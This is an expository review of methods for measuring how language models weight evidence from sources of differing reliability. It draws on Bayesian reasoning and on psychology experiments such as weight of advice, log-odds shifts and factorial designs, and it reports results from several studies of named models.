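# Measuring how language models weight evidence from different sources

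## What weight evidence should have

A large language model answers questions using its prior knowledge and the information in its prompt. Its prior knowledge is whatever it would answer from training alone. The prompt can include the user's remarks, documents that a search tool has fetched, and quotations from third parties. Claims in the prompt often conflict with one another and with the model's prior knowledge, so the answer depends on how much each claim counts. The evidence weight of a claim is how far it moves the model's answer, or the probability the model gives to an answer, other things being equal.

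Suppose a user asks a model whether a small town's museum opened in 1958, 1962, 1965 or 1971. A search tool adds a local newspaper article that gives 1962, and the user mentions having always heard 1958. If the prompt contained neither claim, the model would have answered 1965. A source is any person, institution or document to which the prompt attributes a claim, so the article and the user are both sources.

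One simple policy is to follow the document. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) describes how this policy led a search engine in May 2024 to advise users to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Each answer matched a page the engine had fetched, one a forum joke and the other satire. Relying on the model's memory instead works for well-known subjects but fails for obscure ones, such as a small-town museum. The right answer depends on how good each source is, and we can calculate it with probability theory.

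### From prior to posterior

For now, we ignore the user and the model's memory and treat all four years as equally likely, at 25% each. This starting probability is the prior, and the probability after seeing the evidence is the posterior. We assume that the local paper gets such dates right 70% of the time and that its mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong years.

If the museum opened in 1962, the article would give 1962 with probability 70%. If it opened in some other year, the article would give 1962 with probability 10%, because it would be wrong 30% of the time and a third of those errors would be 1962. The report is therefore seven times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. This factor of seven is the likelihood ratio. For a source that is right with probability r, the ratio is r divided by (1 − r)/3, or 3r/(1 − r).

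Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 3 become 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and each piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to them. In the example the log-odds go from −1.10 to 0.85, a shift of 1.95. The convenience of this scale is that the shift does not depend on the starting point, whereas the gain in percentage points does:

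| Source is right | Odds multiply by | Log-odds shift | A prior of 25% becomes | A prior of 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | −1.85 | 5% | 19% |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 25% | 60% |
| 40% | 2 | 0.69 | 40% | 75% |
| 70% | 7 | 1.95 | 70% | 91% |
| 95% | 57 | 4.04 | 95% | 99% |

When a question has four possible answers, a source that is right only 40% of the time still raises the probability of the answer it names, because guessing would be right 25% of the time. A report from a source that is right 25% of the time carries no information, and a report from a less accurate source should lower the probability of the answer it names. If a source that is right 5% of the time names 1962, the other three years become more likely. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009), a study of how to reconcile contradictory web databases, calls a source "good" if it is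 more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. With four options, that means being right more than 25% of the time. The paper's general formula for the strength of a report is nr/(1 − r), where r is the source's accuracy and n is the number of possible false values, so a source that is right 70% of the time provides stronger evidence when there are more possible false values.

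We can now add the other sources. If the user is right about such things 40% of the time, their remark doubles the odds of 1958. The quickest way to combine conflicting reports is to give each year a score, multiply it by the factor from each source, and divide by the total. Starting from an even prior, 1962 scores 7, 1958 scores 2 and the remaining two years score 1 each, so 1962 has a probability of 7/11 (64%) and 1958 has 2/11 (18%). If the model's training also makes 1965 twice as likely as each of the other years, 1965 scores 2 as well, and 1962 falls to 7/12 (58%), which still makes it the most likely year. But a model whose training puts 90% on 1965, with the rest spread evenly, should put 73% on 1965 and only 19% on 1962 after seeing the same article and remark. A fixed ranking of documents over memory, or of memory over documents, can't give both answers.

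*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "weight" in a second sense, to mean the number of new observations that a belief is worth. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty may both predict heads with probability 50%. After one more head, the first person's probability rises to 60% and the second's to about 51%. When the thing to learn is itself a rate, as with the coin, a probability alone does not show how firmly the evidence supports it. In the museum case, however, the reliabilities are known and the reports are independent, so the posterior probabilities already include all the relevant information from the earlier reports.

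### Reliability, independence and lineage

Source reliability, r in the formula, is the probability that a source's report is correct. It measures how often the source errs but not which wrong answers it gives, so the calculation also had to assume that errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers. Suppose instead that 1962 is a common mistake, perhaps because the foundation stone bears that date, and accounts for two thirds of the paper's errors. The paper is still right 70% of the time, but the likelihood ratio for a report of 1962 drops from 7 to 3.5 and the posterior from 70% to 54%. Dong and colleagues make the same correction for out-of-date values, which turn up more often than other false ones.

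A second source, a regional encyclopedia that is also right 70% of the time, gives 1962 too. If its editors worked from their own records, the odds multiply by seven again, to 49 to 3, and the posterior rises to about 94%. If they copied the date from the local paper, the posterior stays at 70%.

The two cases differ in how likely both reports are to be wrong. If the museum really opened in 1958, two reporters who err separately will both name 1962 with probability 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the second copies the first, the probability is 10%. Reports are independent when their errors are unrelated given the truth, meaning that once the fact is fixed, one source's mistake gives no information about the other's. Independent reports may still agree most of the time, since they track the same fact. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that ten independent reports can all make the same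 error, and that a single report can be right. In the example, the 6% left over after two independent reports is the chance that both reporters have named the same wrong year.

Whether reports are independent depends on their lineage, the path from an original observation to the text the model reads. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, use "relay" for a messenger who passes on a record faithfully without observing anything new. A relay may have its own name, its own web address and its own prose style, and its agreement still adds nothing. (Reports that share an origin but add some information of their own fall in between.)

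Lineage matters more because even a careful reader generally cannot recover it from the reports themselves. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this with a two-option case in which two reports agree and each source is right 70% of the time. The correct posterior is 70% if one report is a copy and 84.5% if they are independent. The wording is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports and their reliability must give the same answer to both, and that answer will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in at least one case. With four options, the correct posteriors are 70% and 94%, and the unavoidable error rises to 12 points. Similar wording can suggest copying but does not establish it, since independent observers of a simple fact will often describe it in the same words.

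### Three standards for "too much"

Calling a weight too large requires a standard to compare it with. Researchers use three, and a model can meet one while failing another.

The most demanding standard is the exact posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives when the prompt states every reliability and every dependence between reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses this standard. Each problem has a hidden yes-or-no state and two sources that give three reports each. The prompt states the prior, the 65% reliability of a single report and how strongly reports from the same source depend on each other. Because the state exists only inside the problem, training data has no bearing on it, and the correct probability follows from the prompt alone.

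Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, apply the standard to real four-option exam questions. Their prompt describes a predictor with a stated accuracy r whose errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, and the benchmark is the shift log(3r/(1 − r)) from the table above. Here the model has prior knowledge, so they estimate the prior from its answers to the same question without the hint. The comparison holds only if the model accepts the description of the predictor, which it may not. A person told that a predictor is right 5% of the time might reasonably doubt the description and hedge.

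Scoring a model against an exact posterior also fails to separate errors in judging sources from errors in arithmetic. A model that judges each source's reliability correctly but multiplies badly gets the same poor score as one that ignores reliability. The arithmetic is not an obstacle for some recent models. When Shao and colleagues grouped the reports under their sources, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both large commercial models, each missed the correct probability by more than 0.001 on at most six of the 2,976 problems.

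Coherence is a weaker standard, which requires only that a model's own probabilities be consistent with Bayes' rule. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) elicits four probabilities from the model: its prior, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, and its posterior. Suppose a model gives the date 1962 a prior probability of 40%. It then estimates that the probability of seeing an article that gives 1962 is 60% if the date is right and 20% if it is wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 3, so its posterior should be 67%. If it answers 85%, it has given the article more weight than its own figures justify.

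The coherence standard can be applied without knowing the true answer, so it extends to moral judgments and forecasts. Atwell and colleagues use it to study when a model defers to a user more than the user's opinion warrants as evidence. The standard assumes that the percentages a model states are meaningful. They treat these percentages as behavioural commitments and make no claim about the model's internal workings, which seems appropriately cautious. Coherence cannot reveal a bad estimate that the model applies consistently. For example, a model passes if it rates a satirical site as 95% reliable and changes its answer exactly as much as a 95% reliable source warrants.

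In a matched comparison, which uses no probabilities, the experimenter writes two prompts that differ in one feature and compares the answers. If the feature has no bearing on the truth, the correct difference is zero, and any systematic difference means the model is giving weight to something irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues did this with 500 scenarios and 13 models. Among other features, they varied the order in which conflicting reports appear in the prompt, separately from the order of the events the reports describe. Report order shifted the choice between two candidate answers by 43.7 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and by 0.2 points in OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

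A model makes a mistake if its answer changes when only an irrelevant feature of the evidence changes. This is hard to dispute because it doesn't depend on how reliable the sources are. The difficulty is showing that the feature is irrelevant and that nothing else changed with it. The order of documents on the page is fairly safe to treat as irrelevant. A professor's title is not, since professors may well be right more often, and even an article's length could reflect the care that went into it. When the feature is relevant, as when Zhang and colleagues swap the track records of two sources that disagree, the comparison still shows whether the model responds and in which direction, but not how large the response should be. A model that fully accepts every document, regardless of order, will also pass a test of order.

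### When nobody knows the reliability

Most real prompts don't state how reliable their sources are, though a reader can sometimes infer it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) attributes claims to 132 real news outlets and takes each outlet's reliability from a composite of published ratings. It also asks models to rate the outlets. The models' own ratings help show whether a model misjudges an outlet's reliability or judges it correctly but fails to use that estimate, two failures that look alike from the model's answers alone. However, the prompt has the form "S said the answer is C", and the model has no other evidence that the outlet said this. A wary reader would discount claims from good and bad outlets alike for that reason.

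A model might read an unsigned web page on a subject where no track record exists, and go from 25% to 90% on the option the page names. From an even prior, a posterior of 90% is correct if the source is 90% reliable, and a posterior of 50% is correct if it is 50% reliable. Every possible response is correct for some reliability, so we can't say the model overweighted the page without a reason to think the page is less reliable than the response implies. A rough estimate of reliability is enough to judge the response, but sometimes there is no basis for even an average. A reader who does have one, because they think the page is equally likely to be a 50% source or a 90% source, should treat its one report as coming from a 70% source, and can be held to that.

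Pham and Tran argue that the weight a model should give retrieved documents depends on how often those documents are right in the setting where the model works. That rate is a property of the whole stream of questions and documents, so it can't be determined from a single prompt. They score +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A model that always follows the document then averages +0.8 where 90% of documents are right and −0.4 where 30% are, even though it behaves the same way on every prompt.

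## How the weight is measured: methods taken from the study of human judgment

All of these standards require measuring how much the evidence changed the model's answer. Psychologists had to measure the same thing in people, who often cannot tell how much a piece of evidence swayed them, so they designed experiments that infer the effect from people's answers alone. Researchers have adapted several of these designs to language models. This changes the procedure as well as the wording, because a model can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering its earlier answers.

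### Weight of advice

In a judge-adviser experiment, a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. Ilan Yaniv and other psychologists summarise the outcome as the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the judge covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first dates the museum to 1950, hears 1970 and settles on 1956 has moved 6 of the 20 years toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.3. People usually move only part of the way, a habit called egocentric discounting, according to the literature summarised in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which includes Yaniv (2004) and a review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006). How far they move depends on what they already know, how sure they are, how expert the adviser seems and how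 much is at stake. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reports that in experiments with numerical estimates, people shifted almost 50% toward advice they considered perfect, about 30% toward average advice and about 10% toward bad advice.

A low weight can be correct. If the judge's and the adviser's errors are independent and neither person's estimates tend to be too high or too low, the most accurate weighted average of their estimates gives the advice a weight of σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_A²), where σ_J and σ_A are the typical sizes of the judge's and the adviser's errors. This weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate and 0.8 if the adviser's typical error is half the judge's. If the judge's typical error is half the adviser's, the right weight is 0.2, so even a weight of 0.3 is too high.

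The ratio becomes unstable when the initial estimate is close to the advice. A judge who moves from 1969 to 1972 after hearing 1970 gets a weight of 3. Researchers usually clip such values to 1, but *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) sets the limit at 5 to keep the cases in which people become more confident than their adviser. With a model, the experimenter can ask for the initial and final estimates in separate conversations, which keeps the first answer out of the model's context for the second. Both estimates vary from run to run, so the experimenter should compare averages over many runs.

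A model that combines two outside predictions without making one of its own needs a different formula. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, gave GPT-4 predictions from two sources, which the prompt might label as a human and a machine-learning algorithm, along with each source's most recent performance. They measured each source's influence by how close GPT-4's final prediction came to it:

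weight of the human = |algorithm − final| / (|human − final| + |algorithm − final|)

If the human predicts 40, the algorithm predicts 60 and GPT-4's final prediction is 55, the human's weight is 5/20, or 0.25. The formula works as long as the final prediction lies between the other two. A final prediction of 70 is above both, yet it also gives the human a weight of 10/40, or 0.25. The formula also doesn't account for what GPT-4 would have predicted on its own.

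Neither formula suits multiple-choice questions, where the options are not points on a scale. One could treat the advice as a probability of 100% for the option it names and calculate how much of the distance from its prior to 100% the model covers, but the correct weight of advice would then depend on the prior, even when the evidence is the same. The newspaper in the museum example should move a prior of 25% to 70%, which is a weight of 0.60, and a prior of 60% to 91%, which is a weight of 0.78.

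### The log-odds shift

The log-odds shift comes from experiments in the 1960s in which Ward Edwards and colleagues described two bags of poker chips to people, drew chips from one of the bags, and asked for the odds on which bag it was. Bayes' rule determines how far each chip should move the log-odds, so the experimenters could express each response as a fraction of the correct shift. They usually found that people adjusted their odds too little.

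An experimenter can ask a model the same question many times and count its answers, rather than have it state the odds once as a person does. Guo and colleagues ran each exam question 500 times with a hint and 500 times without one on two small open models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, and 200 times each way on a third, SmolLM3-3B. If a model gives an answer in k of n runs, they estimate the log-odds of that answer as log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)). Adding ½ to each count keeps the estimate finite when the model always or never gives the answer.

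Suppose a model picks 1962 in 125 of 500 runs without the newspaper article and in 350 of 500 runs with it. The formula gives a shift of about 1.94. The standard error from random variation is about 0.14. With 20 runs of each prompt, it would be about 0.7, which is too large to tell a good source from a mediocre one.

There is also a limit to how large a shift the method can measure. With 500 runs, the estimated log-odds cannot exceed 6.9. If the model already gives an answer in 495 of 500 runs, that answer's log-odds are 4.5, so even conclusive evidence cannot produce a measured shift above 2.4. Guo and colleagues found that, in each of the three models, the average shift from a hint was roughly constant for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%, so a single number is a fair summary of the hint's effect.

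A quicker method is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer just before it writes one. These probabilities need calibrating first. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that the probabilities of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, matched its accuracy best after they divided its raw scores by 3.3. With two options, the log-odds are the difference between the two raw scores, so without this correction every shift in log-odds would have been 3.3 times as large.

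### Factorial designs and swaps

A claim and the name of its source usually arrive together, so a single shift in judgment cannot show how much each contributed. Norman Anderson's information integration theory (1981) separates their effects with a factorial design, which pairs every source with every claim. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) used the method to study credibility. In one experiment, people judged the value of used cars after reading estimates from sources with more or less mechanical expertise.

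Suppose a novice's estimates of $4,000 and $6,000 lead people to value a car at $4,800 and $5,200, while the same estimates from a mechanic lead to valuations of $4,300 and $5,700. Raising the estimate from $4,000 to $6,000 increases the valuation by $400 when the source is the novice and by $1,400 when it is the mechanic. The $1,000 difference between these effects is called the interaction, and it measures how much the mechanic's expertise counts. Comparing average valuations would miss it, because the average is $5,000 for both sources.

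Factorial designs can also show how a reader combines several reports. Birnbaum and his colleagues found that one source's report counted for less when the other source was more credible, as it would in a weighted average. Bayes' rule adds log-odds instead, and the two rules give different results when the added support is weak. In the museum example, the newspaper article alone gives 1962 a probability of 70%. Under Bayes' rule, an independent report of the same date from a source that is right 40% of the time should raise this to 82%, whereas averaging the two reliabilities would lower it to 55%.

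Zhang and colleagues gave each scenario eight versions by crossing three features: whether a source had been right in seven or four of its last eight reports, whether the current evidence fully identified its subject, and whether two reports came from separate observations. A feature's effect can still depend on what the design holds fixed. In the eight-version design, replacing a shared observation with separate ones changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 percentage points. In another comparison, which kept two messages and two messengers throughout, the same replacement changed them by 42.3 points.

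Guo and colleagues' hints also form a factorial design, because each question appears with a hint from a professor, from the user's friend and from the user's dog. The shift each hint caused was close to the sum of one term for the source and one for the question and suggested answer. When a friend's hint moved a model a long way, a dog's hint usually did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 across the three models. An experimenter who tested different sources on different questions could therefore attribute a large shift to the source when it was due to the question.

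When two sources already disagree, a matched swap needs only two prompts. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people the same articles under the names of trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the sources exchange track records and nothing else changes. If the sources support answers A and B, the effect is:

effect = P(B when B's source has the better record) − P(B when A's source has the better record)

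If a model chooses B in 70% of scenarios in the first condition and 20% in the second, the effect is the difference, 50 percentage points. A general preference for B cancels out because it raises both percentages. Among the models that could recognise the better record almost every time, the effect ranged from 0 to 100 points.

A large evidence weight can produce only a small change in percentage points. If something else in the prompt makes a model choose A almost every time, the swap might raise the probability of B only from 0.1% to 2%. That is a gain of about 2 points but a log-odds shift of about 3, which is more than a source that is right 70% of the time should cause. Forced choices also record only which option the model picked, so repeated runs are useful here as well.

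Changing only the source is harder with real material. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose among items from different websites, pairs items that meet exactly the same requirements of a request. It removes the websites' names from titles and snippets, then shows each pair four times so that each item appears with each source label in each position. This separates a preference for a label from a preference for an item or its position.

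### How firmly a model holds an answer

The effect of a new report also depends on how much evidence supports the current answer. Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how much of it there is). Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in seventeen are equally good evidence that it favours heads. Heads are ahead by three in both cases, so the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 77%. Three out of three looks much more convincing, and Griffin and Tversky found that people's confidence depends more on strength than on weight.

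Li and colleagues measure how firmly language models hold an answer. They told nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters that a coin had a fixed but unknown probability of heads, and gave each model evidence about it. In one version, called a record, the prompt lists the outcomes one by one. In another, called a summary, it gives only the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin, so an ideal observer who initially considers every probability of heads equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, predicts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) in either case.

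Li and colleagues then added new tosses, usually sixteen, of which 25% or 75% were heads, and asked for the estimate again. They repeated this for different proportions of heads in the old evidence and fitted a regression:

estimate = c + a × (old proportion of heads) + S × (new proportion of heads)

The coefficient a is how much the old evidence still matters, S is how much the new evidence matters, and c is a constant. With m new tosses, the number of observations that the old belief is worth is:

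w = m·a/S

An ideal observer who has seen 64 old and 16 new tosses has a = 64/82, or 0.78, and S = 16/82, or 0.195, so w = 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64. The denominator is 82 rather than 80 because the prior counts as two tosses. Because w depends on the ratio of a to S, a model that states every probability too cautiously and halves both coefficients still gets 64. A model with w = 20 gives the new tosses too much weight relative to the old ones, and one with w = 150 gives them too little.

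Across the nine models, 64 observations were worth between 20 and 53 as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The results depended on the question as well. One question asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses and the other for the probability of heads on the next toss, which for an ideal observer are the same quantity. These are the values of w in the five larger models that gave usable answers to both:

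| Model | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The values were wrong by an average factor of 2.1 in the models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest, so the larger models were not more accurate. The regression does not create the difference between records and summaries. Li and colleagues also selected records and summaries that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, within two percentage points, and added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times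 as far after a record, and in Qwen3-32B it moved about equally far after both. An assistant that replaces a long conversation with a summary may therefore give the same answers at first but react differently to the next piece of evidence.

Most of the error disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B then gave 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. The models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. In 183 cases, Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that would change the answer, and its answer followed the wrong count in 179 of them. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon, with its reasoning mode off, and Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be turned off, gave both forms a weight close to 64. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning off, weighted a record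 as 67 to 72 observations and a summary as 39 to 49.

Li and colleagues propose that the models work out the amount of evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than storing a running total. To test this in Llama-3.1-8B, they blocked the model's access to the first 48 outcomes in a record of 64 while it processed the text after the record. The record's influence on the current prediction fell to 34% of its former size, and its value, measured in observations, fell to 29%. They also changed predictions directly by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses erased most of this change, while a real record that produced the same prediction kept over 40% of its influence. In Qwen3.8-27B, the artificial change lasted at least as long as a real record's influence. Most of that model's layers carry a running state forward, so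 the proposed explanation may not hold for every model design.

### Disagreement between readouts

Li and colleagues' two questions are different readouts, or ways of eliciting what a model believes. They also used a third readout, the probability that the model gives to "H" as the next letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, this probability followed a record of 64 outcomes with a slope of 0.74, where 1 means that it matches the proportion of heads exactly. It barely changed with a rate stated by a source, with a slope of 0.01. For the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, the slopes were 0.02 for the record and 0.99 for the stated rate. An experimenter who used only one of these two readouts would conclude that the model ignores either testimony or observations, depending on the readout.

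A model's stated confidence raises a similar problem. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) finds that token probabilities track the evidence for an answer and whether it is correct, while confidence stated in words more closely tracks the model's readiness to commit to the answer. Stated trust can also miss changes in weight. When both predictors in the study by Feng and colleagues made large errors, labelling one as human lowered its weight by about 1.5 points out of 100 but had no clear effect on the trust score GPT-4 gave it.

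Ratings and decisions can also differ. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed 40 model versions the same answer and told each one either that it had written the answer or that another model had. The models rated the answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own. In a separate task, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. A 100% success rate could hide an effect of the label on corrections, but the result still means that a small change in ratings is weak evidence about what a model will do.

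The right readout depends on the purpose. If an agent will act on its choices, the experimenter should measure those choices. The model's stated percentages matter when a person will read them, even if the token probabilities disagree.

### Order, chance and wording

People sometimes give more weight to the earliest evidence (primacy) and sometimes to the latest (recency). Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) explained part of the difference by whether people revise their opinion after each item or judge once at the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found that the timing of the question also affects models, but in the opposite direction from people. They also found stronger order effects in newer models than in their predecessors. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite trend in one family, where the order effect shrinks from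 43.7 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B to 28.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 8.2 in Qwen3.8-27B. The trend probably depends on the task and the models.

An order effect is easy to confuse with a sensible response to time. If the latest event always appears last in the prompt, a model that gives more weight to recent events will behave like one that gives more weight to the end of the text. Zhang and colleagues varied position and timing separately, which showed that Qwen3.5-27B responded strongly to both. Its choices also changed by 52.3 points with the timing of events.

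Even when the order of the options changes a model's answer, it may only be breaking a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) asked four models which of two summaries was better, with no option to call them equal. Reversing the order changed which one the model chose in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A model with no preference still has to choose one, and *Fragile Preferences* (2025) points out that earlier work had not established whether such effects break ties or distort real preferences. The usual remedy is to present both orders and average the results, which removes the bias from the average but makes a model that always picks the first option look the same as one that is indifferent. Reporting the results for each order separately makes it possible to tell these models apart.

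A model can change its answers even when the prompt stays the same, so Satla and Nagaraj compared each altered prompt with an exact repeat of the original. When they changed the labels on the answer options of 50 reasoning questions, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, still got 39 right, but eleven of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, so relabelling accounts for roughly seven of the eleven. Reordering the options changed about 8 more answers per hundred than repetition did in a group of 18 model versions, and less than 1 more per hundred in another group of 13.

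Small changes in wording also affect a model's estimates. Li and colleagues introduced the same coin record with four different sentences, and the estimated number of heads per hundred differed between wordings by an average of 0.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5.1 in Qwen3-8B. They used these differences as a threshold when testing whether two forms of evidence have the same effect. Text that contains no evidence can have a larger influence. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant structured text to their scenarios, the order effect in Qwen3.5-27B fell from 41.8 to 16.0 points. Without that control, they would have credited the whole improvement to the useful notes they tested next.

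### Earlier answers in the context

When an experimenter asks for an initial answer and then adds advice in the same conversation, the model can see its first answer. To measure the effect of this, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded its confidence. They then asked again, either showing its first answer or replacing it with "xx". When the model received no advice and its first answer was hidden, its second confidence was almost exactly what Bayes' rule implies. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high, although it had learned nothing new.

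Simple copying does not explain this. In a control experiment with easy questions about odd and even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. It seems to matter whether the answer is the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that six open models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

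The prompt could also include advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues divided the model's change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule requires. With the first answer hidden, the average ratio was 2.58 for advice that contradicted the model and 1.10 for advice that agreed with it. Part of this gap may come from the percentage scale. If a model is 75% confident, advice with 80% accuracy should raise its confidence to 92% by agreeing or lower it to 43% by disagreeing. Since confidence must stay between 0% and 100%, the ratio in this example can reach at most 1.4 for agreement and 2.3 for disagreement. The model still overreacted to contradiction, because its final confidence after opposing advice was on average 30 points below the Bayesian value.

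Earlier answers can also distort tests of coherence, because these tests ask for several probabilities. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a task from a study with human participants. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and one of them has recently performed surgery. The models estimated the probability of each arrangement before and after learning about the surgery, and also how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. The questions came in a single conversation, as they had for the human participants.

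When the questions about surgery rates came first, all 210 of Claude's final probabilities were 100%. When they came last, the median was 95%. The models nearly always gave 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery, and 100% is the only final probability consistent with that figure. People showed a smaller order effect. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate conversations, so that a question about which source had the better record could not influence the later choice between the sources. A test in one conversation instead measures whether the model stays consistent with figures it has already written down.

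### What carries over from people to models

The designs and measures carry over well to models, and some work better on models than on people. A person who has answered a question with a hint cannot answer it again as if the hint had never existed, so experimenters have to use different people for the two conditions or accept that the first answer affects the second. A model can start from the same text hundreds of times, which is how Guo and colleagues measured a shift for each question.

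Five hundred runs of one model are like five hundred answers from one person rather than one answer from each of five hundred people. They give a precise figure for that model and that prompt. A study needs many questions and wordings to support a claim about sources in general, and many models to support a claim about language models. Li and colleagues therefore base their uncertainty intervals on independently generated records and wordings.

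Results from single prompts may also not hold in longer conversations. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) studied people who talked with either a person or a language model about how much money to donate. It concludes that the attitudes a model expresses when prompted in isolation may not carry over to the advice it gives in natural conversation.

Applying psychology's explanations to models requires more evidence than using its experimental designs. Zhang and colleagues borrow distinctions from cognitive science to define their measurements but don't assume that models share the human mechanisms. Similar behaviour can come from different processes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared people with GPT and Gemini models in repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs. After a rare event, people's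 sensitivity to it rose and fell over many later choices, while the models mostly responded to the latest outcome and nearly ignored earlier ones.

People may favour recent evidence because they forget earlier evidence, but a language model can still access all of the text. MIT News describes two features of transformers, the standard design for language models, that could create position effects without forgetting: the model can use only the preceding words as context for each word, and it receives explicit information about word positions.

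Psychologists also attribute the appeal of repeated claims partly to fluency, the ease with which people process something familiar, and conformity partly to fear of disapproval. A model that favours repeated claims or gives way to a user behaves similarly, but it could do so because of patterns in its training text or because training rewarded agreement. To choose between these explanations, an experimenter has to change the proposed cause directly, as Li and colleagues did when they hid part of the record from Llama-3.1-8B.

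## Stated accuracy, track record and motive

The simplest test of source weighting is to tell the model how often each source is right, so that it doesn't have to estimate reliability itself. The model should then give more weight to a source with a higher stated accuracy, and Bayes' rule determines how much more.

### When the prompt states the accuracy

Guo and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, with 200 four-option exam questions for each model. The hint came from the independent predictor described earlier, and only its stated accuracy, r, changed between versions. The predictor's errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, so the correct shift is log(3r/(1 − r)). The table compares this with the measured shifts and gives the accuracy that would justify each one.

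| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Shift in Qwen3.5-2B | Accuracy that would justify it | Shift in Gemma 4-E2B | Accuracy that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 71% | 1.72 | 65% |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 81% | 1.52 | 60% |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 83% | 1.59 | 62% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 86% | 1.61 | 63% |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 90% | 1.68 | 64% |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 95% | 1.91 | 69% |
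| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 96% | 2.10 | 73% |

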